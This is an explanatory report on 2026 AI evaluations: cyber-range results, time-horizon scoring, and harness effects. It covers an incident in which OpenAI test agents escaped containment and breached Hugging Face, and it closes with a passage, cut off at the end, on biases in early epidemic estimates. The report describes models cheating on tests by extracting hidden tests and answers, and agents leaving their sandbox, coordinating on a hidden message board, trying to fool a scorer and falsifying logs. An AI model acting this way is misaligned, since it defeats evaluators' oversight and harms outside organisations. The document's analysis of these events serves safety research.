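The hardest test that Mythos Preview passed was "The Last Ones," a cyber range, or simulated computer network, that an AI model has to break into to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain that includes scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according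 to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts are weak evidence of the model's long-run success rate. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent. A model with a true success rate of 6.7 percent would succeed in three or more of ten attempts only 2.5 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 65.2 percent would succeed in three or fewer equally rarely.

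In May, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice the earlier version's success rate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes more than a third of the time by chance. The results on "Cooling Tower," a simulated attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, and the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

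For an attacker who can keep trying, the difference between 7 and 65 percent may not matter much. Even at 7 percent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about one half. In a real network, however, the early failures might alert the defenders. The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and it did not penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, but concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to.

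### Seven days with Kimi K3

The clearest case of an assessment completed within a week is that of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27. The British and American institutes issued a joint assessment on July 23, while the weights were still private.

The institutes found that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models. It completed 17 steps of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The institutes also asked it to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

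*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied on a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. The model's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark. AISI planned to run its usual tests once the weights were public.

Kimi K3 also finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in April. Kimi K3 was behind the leading models, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the task. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or control who uses it.

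| Model and month of the report | Attempts that finished The Last Ones | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3, July | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the models reliably by successes alone, because the intervals overlap. The average number of steps completed is more informative, since it also uses the failed attempts.

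### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11, 71 or more than 270 hours

METR measures how long a task an AI model can handle. It collects software tasks, estimates how long each would take a skilled person, and runs the model on them. It then fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person would need and β describes how quickly the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's *50 percent time horizon*. A horizon of ten hours does not mean that the model works for ten hours without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. It means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person ten hours.

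To find h, METR needs tasks that the model usually solves and tasks that it usually fails. Very long tasks are scarce because someone has to write each one and work out how long a person would take. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon is longer than any task in the test set, and small differences in its results change the estimate greatly. Suppose the ten longest tasks would each take a person 20 hours, and β is 1. By this formula, a model that solves eight of them has a horizon of 80 hours, and one that solves nine has a horizon of 180 hours.

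When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had previously tested using the same setup. In some tasks, the model submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests that would judge its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported how the estimate changed under three ways of scoring such attempts.

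| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, can underestimate a model, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with long tasks it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

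The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for a model that probably continues it, but would be a poor way to recognize a capability jump, which is by definition a departure from the trend.

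OpenAI had given METR access to both the model and a version without its usual restrictions, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR said it had not changed its conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### GPT-6 Astra: two scores on the same day

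ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, and they are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the test published two top scores for the model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The tests used the same model but different *harnesses*. A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. In the foundation's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, used features designed by OpenAI that preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six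 levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score with the Provider Adapter, but without the adapter the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent. A team that had tested only the standard harness at low effort would therefore have reported a very different level of capability.

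In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 percent with the 99.9 percent that Astra scored in a different harness. The Next Web explained this mistake, and admitted having made it, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The gain in the standard harness is still very large, and ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change."

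Some of the difference that people noticed in September had already appeared in July. OpenAI had found that the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed two settings to prevent this, Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but the foundation's later results for Astra support the explanation.

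Comparing a new model with older models in the same harness helps show whether it is a break from the trend. The harness that brings out the most capability is better for judging what users could do with the model, because capable users will find good tools.

### Why a failed test rarely proves inability

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, computing budget and effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do. One genuine success proves that a model can do something, at least under the test conditions, but a failure shows only that it did not succeed with the elicitation the testers tried. Cloudflare's engineers had the same problem in 2014, when they failed to extract a private key with Heartbleed and a member of the public did it later that day.

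Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower in April after getting stuck in the ordinary office network, before it reached the industrial controls. AISI therefore warned that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such controls. On The Last Ones, the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A higher limit might have turned some of its seven failures into successes.

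Testers can make a failure more informative by confirming that their setup works, trying several harnesses, and raising the budget until the score stops improving. If every variation fails, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability, though someone may still find a better method later. Testers also need to check successes, because models can cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

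AISI repeatedly underestimated how fast AI cyber capabilities were improving. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

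The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 74 to 100 percent, so this result is much less uncertain than the 3 of 10 in April.

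GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours, the figure reported in headlines. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI intended. It let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore showed what the models could do once they had a foothold in a network, but not whether they could get one. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no security team was watching for intruders.

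AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the models found attack paths that AISI staff had not intentionally placed. The institute described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling," according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, since larger budgets, better tools or human help could improve it. But the results are not a minimum estimate of the harm the models would do in the real world, where they would face safeguards, defenders and messier networks.

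The tests quickly established how the models performed under AISI's conditions, but the models' effect on real organizations was still a matter of judgment. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. His agency nevertheless advised organizations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

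Skeptics had argued earlier in the year that the danger was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe, as Epoch AI noted. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the same abilities could do without safeguards, or after criminals have had more time to learn to use them.

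AISI also did not find the upper limit of the two Astra models' cyber abilities, because they solved its hardest cyber range. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur writes that AISI plans to isolate the next version of Zero Energy better and run it from one starting position outside the network and one inside.

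## AI agent incidents of 2026: how long detection and explanation took

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike an institute testing a new AI model, Hugging Face didn't know which model it was dealing with or when the activity had begun. It cut the agents off within about two and a half days. OpenAI took another week to realize that the agents were its own.

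The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

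| Date | Event | Days since the breach began |
|---|---|---|
| July 11 | Agents first extract data from a Hugging Face server | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the breach to its own agents | 9 |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly | 10 |
| July 27 | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 16 |
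| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs | 46 |

### Two months of earlier signs

Counting from July 11 leaves out the time when OpenAI could have prevented the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent first left a message for other agents on May 12, during training. On May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

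On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the service, and the next day responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

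OpenAI had therefore detected the problem in June and understood part of the mechanism. But its staff misjudged the possible consequences, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the June 27 alert also reached the right people, who let the run continue.

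### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on July 16 that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but that nobody knew which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, about later activity against OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the breach. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on July 20 and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

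Before July 20, each company had part of the evidence and neither knew what the other had. Once they shared it, they made the connection in less than a day. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI by itself.

### What each investigator could examine

Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the attack from a record of more than 17,000 events, and said this took hours when it would usually take days. The first models it tried, which other companies hosted, refused because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. The final reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

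OpenAI had the most evidence, including the agents' written reasoning and training records. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. OpenAI found that the main model, an internal research prototype, had increasingly probed its surroundings for shortcuts during one of its training runs and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the prototype, which OpenAI had locked away, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

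On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were a poor guide to how common the behavior was, like Lancet's eight odd samples in the Omicron case. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had joined the attack. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its author. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

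Reading that much text without AI would have taken the investigators far longer than six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of it, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

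### What the agents were trying to get

Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave much the same explanation on July 21 and kept it in its August report. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

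The investigators based this partly on the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 97 of them as mentioning information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as mentioning solutions or other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully and warned that the two motives were often hard to separate.

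Other evidence favors their view. The agents had already worked out the answers that the test would accept. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so a stolen answer alone would have seemed of little use. Many agents also had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

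Fooling the scorer was therefore probably the more common motive, but the 60-to-30 split is only a rough estimate. All the investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to harm Hugging Face. The disagreement matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents trying to fool the scorer, while removing impossible tasks would take away one of their main reasons to do so.

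### Conflicting statements and corrections

The August reports also differ on whether the agents tampered with the evidence. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its automated graders and monitors. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7 percent. All of these were small, obvious tests, but more skillful tampering would have been harder to find. Both can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from those it gave the investigators.

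OpenAI corrected or added to its first account within days. On July 21, it called the main model a "pre-release model," which suggested customers would soon be using it. On July 28, it said the model was a prototype it had never planned to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections like these don't mean public reporting failed, because readers can see what changed and when.

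### Who controlled the evidence

OpenAI's cooperation made the independent investigation much faster. The company gave the investigators access nine days after it discovered its role, provided more data when they pointed out gaps, and raised the limits on their use of its models. The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

OpenAI also limited the period they could study to June 26 through July 13, and almost all the transcripts they read were from July 7 or later. They agreed not to cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the incident or how training had produced the behavior. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why its model behaved this way and why its staff let the June run continue.

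OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

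More access might not have produced a faster answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Slower disclosures

Other incidents in 2026 took much longer to become known. Where only the month is available, the table gives the shortest and longest possible intervals.

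| Incident | When it happened | Who learned of it, and when | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | from July 11 | the public, July 16 | 5 days |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | the Australian government, September 10 | 84 days |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | from April | the public, July | 2 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Incident confirmed by Google | May | the public, September | 3 to 5 months |

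The Medicare case had two delays. The access was discovered in August, at least 44 days after it happened, and the government heard about it 10 to 40 days after that. Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. The second was a delay in reporting access that someone already knew about.

The Anthropic and Google intervals mix these two kinds of delay. A company may know about an incident for months before confirming it, so the dates do not show how long detection took.

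Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly partly because its software used AI to sort through security alerts and the agents had taken thousands of actions on its systems. An agent that quietly used a single account would have left much less to notice. The table omits incidents that nobody has noticed, so the average delay for all incidents is probably longer than these cases suggest.

### AISI's 122 tests

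AISI ran 122 tests from July 25 to 28 and reported the results in early August, within two weeks. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests. According to Dubach, OpenAI described an incident involving AISI as separate from the Hugging Face breach.

AISI reported how many tests it had run, so readers can calculate a rate of 8.2 percent (10 of 122), with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 percent. The total is missing for the Hugging Face breach. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, but OpenAI redacted the details. If it launched 20,000, the roughly 1,200 that used the message board were 6 percent of them.

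The confidence interval assumes that the runs were independent. That assumption would be badly wrong for the Hugging Face breach, where a few agents' discoveries drew in hundreds of others. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in.

The 8.2 percent figure depends on the tasks, the instructions, the safeguards and how long each agent can keep trying, so even for independent runs it does not estimate how often agents take unsanctioned actions in ordinary use. It also counts every run with an unsanctioned action once, whether the action was trivial or serious.

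OpenAI's own experiments show how much these conditions can matter. After the breach, it measured how often a model compromised outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems. If AISI's rate fell by the same factor, it would be below one in a thousand. A company whose customers ran 100,000 agent tasks a day could still have about 80 unsanctioned actions to find daily.

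## Why first-week estimates err, and in which direction

Epidemiologists have studied the errors in early estimates more closely than most other experts have, because outbreaks recur and they can check early estimates against later surveys. Some of these errors make a new disease look milder than it is and others make it look worse, so whether the first estimate is too low or too high depends on which errors are larger.

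### Deaths come after diagnoses

The *crude fatality ratio* is the number of deaths so far divided by the number of cases so far. It is too low in a growing outbreak, because the people dying today received their diagnosis some time ago, when there were fewer cases. If cases double every T days and death comes D days after diagnosis, then

crude ratio = true ratio × 2^(−D/T)

If cases double every 3 days and deaths lag cases by 14 days, the crude case-fatality ratio is the true ratio multiplied by 2^(−14/3), or about 0.04. A disease that kills 1 percent of diagnosed patients would appear to kill 0.04 percent. Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues (2015) give a slower example in *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*. If cases double every two weeks and deaths are reported three weeks after cases, the crude ratio is too low by a factor of 2.8.

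The delay is itself hard to measure at first, because the quickest deaths are recorded first. Suppose half of the patients who die do so after 7 days and half after 21, while cases double every week. The quick deaths recorded today come from cases of one week ago, and the slow ones from cases of three weeks ago. There were four times as many cases one week ago as three weeks ago, so the records contain four quick deaths for every slow one. An epidemiologist who used these recorded delays to correct the ratio would still get a result about a quarter too low. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* warned of this error early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

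### Infections that nobody counts

*Ascertainment* is the share of real cases that health authorities find and count. Seriously ill people go to a hospital and get tested, while people with a cough often stay at home. If the authorities find every death but only 1 infection in 20, the estimated fatality ratio is 20 times too high.

The two errors can almost cancel out by chance. The table shows a virus that kills 0.5 percent of the people it infects, with a 14-day delay between diagnosis and death.

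| Situation | Effect of delay | Effect of ascertainment | Crude ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases double every 3 days, 1 infection in 20 found | × 0.04 | × 20 | 0.4% |
| Growth slows to a doubling every 14 days | × 0.5 | × 20 | 5% |
| Growth stays fast, but testing finds 1 infection in 5 | × 0.04 | × 5 | 0.1% |

The ratio in the first row is nearly right because its two errors, each at least twentyfold, nearly cancel. Correcting only one would make the estimate much worse. Adjusting only for delay would give 10 percent, and adjusting only for undetected infections would give 0.02 percent. The virus also seems to become twelve times deadlier when the epidemic slows and four times milder when testing improves.

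Which error is larger depends mainly on how many infections are mild. SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2003, was rarely mild, so doctors found most patients, and the delay before deaths was the bigger problem. In late March 2003, about 4 percent of reported patients had died. By the end of the outbreak, 774 of 8,096 had died, or 9.6 percent. COVID-19 had many mild cases. *Estimating Risk for Death from Coronavirus Disease, China, January–February 2020* put the risk of death among confirmed cases as high as 12 percent at the center of the epidemic and at about 1 percent in less affected areas, and cautioned that incomplete detection of cases might have pushed its estimates up. Overwhelmed hospitals probably also explain part of the difference between areas.

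### Mexico, spring 2009

A new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. By May 4, laboratory tests had confirmed 822 cases and 29 deaths in Mexico, a crude fatality ratio of 3.5 percent.

Epidemiologists knew that Mexico had missed most infections, so they estimated the total from travelers. Other countries were closely watching people who returned from Mexico and probably found a larger share of infections than Mexico did. Assuming that visitors and residents faced the same daily risk, epidemiologists could use the share of visitors who came home infected, adjusted for length of stay, to estimate how many residents had caught the virus. Their central estimate was 23,000 infections by about April 23, with a range of 6,000 to 32,000.

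| Basis of the estimate | Deaths | Cases or infections | Fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico's confirmed counts, May 4, 2009 | 29 | 822 | 3.5% |
| First estimate using travelers, May 2009 | 101 | 23,000 | 0.44% |
| The same, with a corrected count of deaths | 21 | 23,000 | 0.09% |
| Blood surveys from 19 countries, 2013 | estimated | 24% of people | about 0.02% |

The traveler method removed most of the ascertainment error within two weeks. Part of the remaining error was in the death count, because 92 of the 101 deaths were only suspected to be from the new virus. Investigators later established that 21 people had died of it by April 23. That count would have made the early estimate about four or five times the later figure, instead of more than twenty times.

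The first analysis found the virus less severe than the 1918 influenza but comparable to the 1957 one. It also used data from an outbreak in La Gloria, a village in Veracruz, where 616 people fell ill and nobody died. If each patient has a chance p of dying, the chance of no deaths is (1 − p)⁶¹⁶, which is 2.5 percent when p is 0.6 percent. The outbreak data therefore ruled out a very deadly virus, but could not distinguish a fatality rate of 0.5 percent from one of 0.02 percent.

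According to *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*, many governments were deciding on vaccine purchases in June 2009, when the upper estimates of fatality were still close to those for the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. More accurate estimates came in late August, after the first epidemics in the Southern Hemisphere had ended.

The best evidence came from antibodies in blood, which reveal past infections whether or not a person felt ill. In *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic*, Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues combined surveys from 19 countries and found that 24 percent of people had caught the virus in its first year. Together with estimates of deaths, this gave a fatality rate of about 0.02 percent.

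By September 11, 2009, the crude ratio of deaths to confirmed cases was still 1.5 percent. Laboratories worldwide had by then confirmed over 209,000 cases and 3,205 deaths, according to Lipsitch in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*. In June, WHO had asked countries to concentrate testing on severe and fatal cases because laboratories were overwhelmed. This was a sensible use of scarce tests, but it made the confirmed cases even less typical of all infections.

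Even with good surveys, the estimated fatality rate depends on how many deaths officials recognize. *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population* estimated that 18.3 percent of New Zealanders had caught the virus and that 45 percent of people with antibodies had noticed no symptoms. The 35 known deaths implied a fatality rate of 0.0045 percent of infections, less than a quarter of the international figure. Part of that gap may exist because doctors attributed some influenza deaths to other causes.

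Fatality estimates also differ because studies define "case" differently. Across 50 published studies of the 2009 virus, the lowest estimate was under 1 death for every 100,000 people counted as cases or infections, and the highest was over 10,000. Studies that counted only laboratory-confirmed cases gave the highest figures, while those that counted all infections gave figures from 1 to 10. Two advisers who agree about the virus can therefore quote fatality rates that differ a thousandfold.

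### Why the estimates of spread held up better

The *reproduction number*, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. The first Mexican analysis put R at 1.4 to 1.6 using three methods based on case records, and at 1.2 using virus genomes. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* (Biggerstaff, Cauchemez and colleagues, 2014) later collected 78 values for the 2009 pandemic, with a median of 1.46.

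Transmission was easier to estimate than the fatality ratio because the share of infections that laboratories find cancels out if it stays constant. If infections grow from N₀ at a rate r per day and laboratories find a share a of them, recorded cases after t days are a × N₀eʳᵗ. Recorded cases then grow at rate r whether a is 5 percent or 50 percent. The error doesn't cancel in the fatality ratio, because poor detection lowers the count of infections much more than the count of deaths. The growth estimate is wrong if a changes, as it may have when Mexico stepped up its surveillance on April 17. If a doubles in a week when infections also double, recorded cases quadruple.

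Past pandemics were also a better guide to the reproduction number, R, than to fatality. Biggerstaff and colleagues give median R values of 1.80 for the 1918 and 1968 pandemics and 1.65 for 1957, so guessing the average of past pandemics would have been fairly close in 2009. The same approach would have failed for fatality, since the 1918 virus was probably at least a hundred times as deadly as the 2009 one.

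Even a small error in R matters, though. In the simplest epidemic model, the share of people eventually infected, z, satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

The simple model predicts that 51 percent of the population will be infected if R is 1.4, and 69 percent if it is 1.7. *Why Was the 2009 Influenza Pandemic in England So Small?* notes that mid-range estimates of R implied that a very large part of the population would fall ill. The surveys' figure of 24 percent was far below both predictions. The model assumes that nobody is immune at the start, that everyone mixes evenly and that nobody changes their behavior, and all three assumptions raise the prediction. Advisers could therefore have a nearly correct R and still badly overestimate the size of the epidemic.

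### People notice the fastest outbreaks first

Early estimates of R also tend to be too high. In the collection by Biggerstaff and colleagues, the 22 values published in 2009 have a median of about 1.7, while the 56 published later have a median of about 1.4. Leaving out the later waves of the pandemic hardly changes the later median. The comparison is rough, because the early studies concentrated on Mexico and include two school outbreaks, but it agrees with results from simulated epidemics, where researchers know the true value and seven common methods often overestimated R at the start.

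Mercer, Glass and Becker attribute early overestimates of R, the average number of people each case infects, partly to which outbreaks researchers study (*Effective reproduction numbers are commonly overestimated early in a disease outbreak*). If twenty towns each have ten infected people and R is 1.5, the worst-hit town will typically have about 22 new cases instead of 15, by chance alone. Doctors there raise the alarm first, so the first estimate of R is 2.2. The town's next round of infections will probably give a value near 1.5, which looks like a slowdown although the virus hasn't changed. Early estimates can also be too high because early outbreaks often occur in schools and other places where people have unusually close contact.

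Imported cases also push the estimate up. If 50 cases are followed by 100, R seems to be 2. But if 40 of the 100 people caught the virus abroad, the original 50 infected only 60 others, and R is 1.2. An early study of New Zealand in 2009 put R at 1.96. *Early Estimation of the Reproduction Number in the Presence of Imported Cases* (Roberts and Nishiura, 2011) accounted for when travelers had been infected and obtained 1.25. *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection* (Brizzi, O’Driscoll and Dorigatti, 2022) addresses a related error. If surveillance misses the first rounds of infection, the known cases seem to have infected more people than they did, so the paper estimates the missed infections from later growth.

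Other errors make estimates of R too low. To convert a growth rate into R, epidemiologists need the generation time, which is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. They usually measure it by asking patients who infected them. In a growing epidemic, most possible sources became infected recently, so the measured intervals are too short. This lowers the estimate of R because, with shorter intervals, each person needs to cause fewer infections to produce the same growth. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, show that the effect can be substantial. In the simplest version of their model, the estimate is 2 − 1/R, where R is the true value, so a true value of 2 is estimated as 1.5.

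Early estimates of R tend to be too high, but not always. In one simulated outbreak in *Correlation of viral loads in disease transmission could affect early estimates*, the estimate was 1.96 on day 26 and 4.02 on day 50. Lowering every early estimate by a fixed amount would therefore make some of them less accurate.

The stated range can also be too narrow. In *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues criticize a common assumption about how much case counts vary by chance. In the first Mexican analysis, one method put R between 1.24 and 1.59 under that assumption. When the team allowed daily counts to vary more, the range was 1.21 to 1.88, nearly twice as wide.

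### Errors of judgment

Advisers who agree may simply have read the same reports. If n advisers make equally uncertain estimates and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

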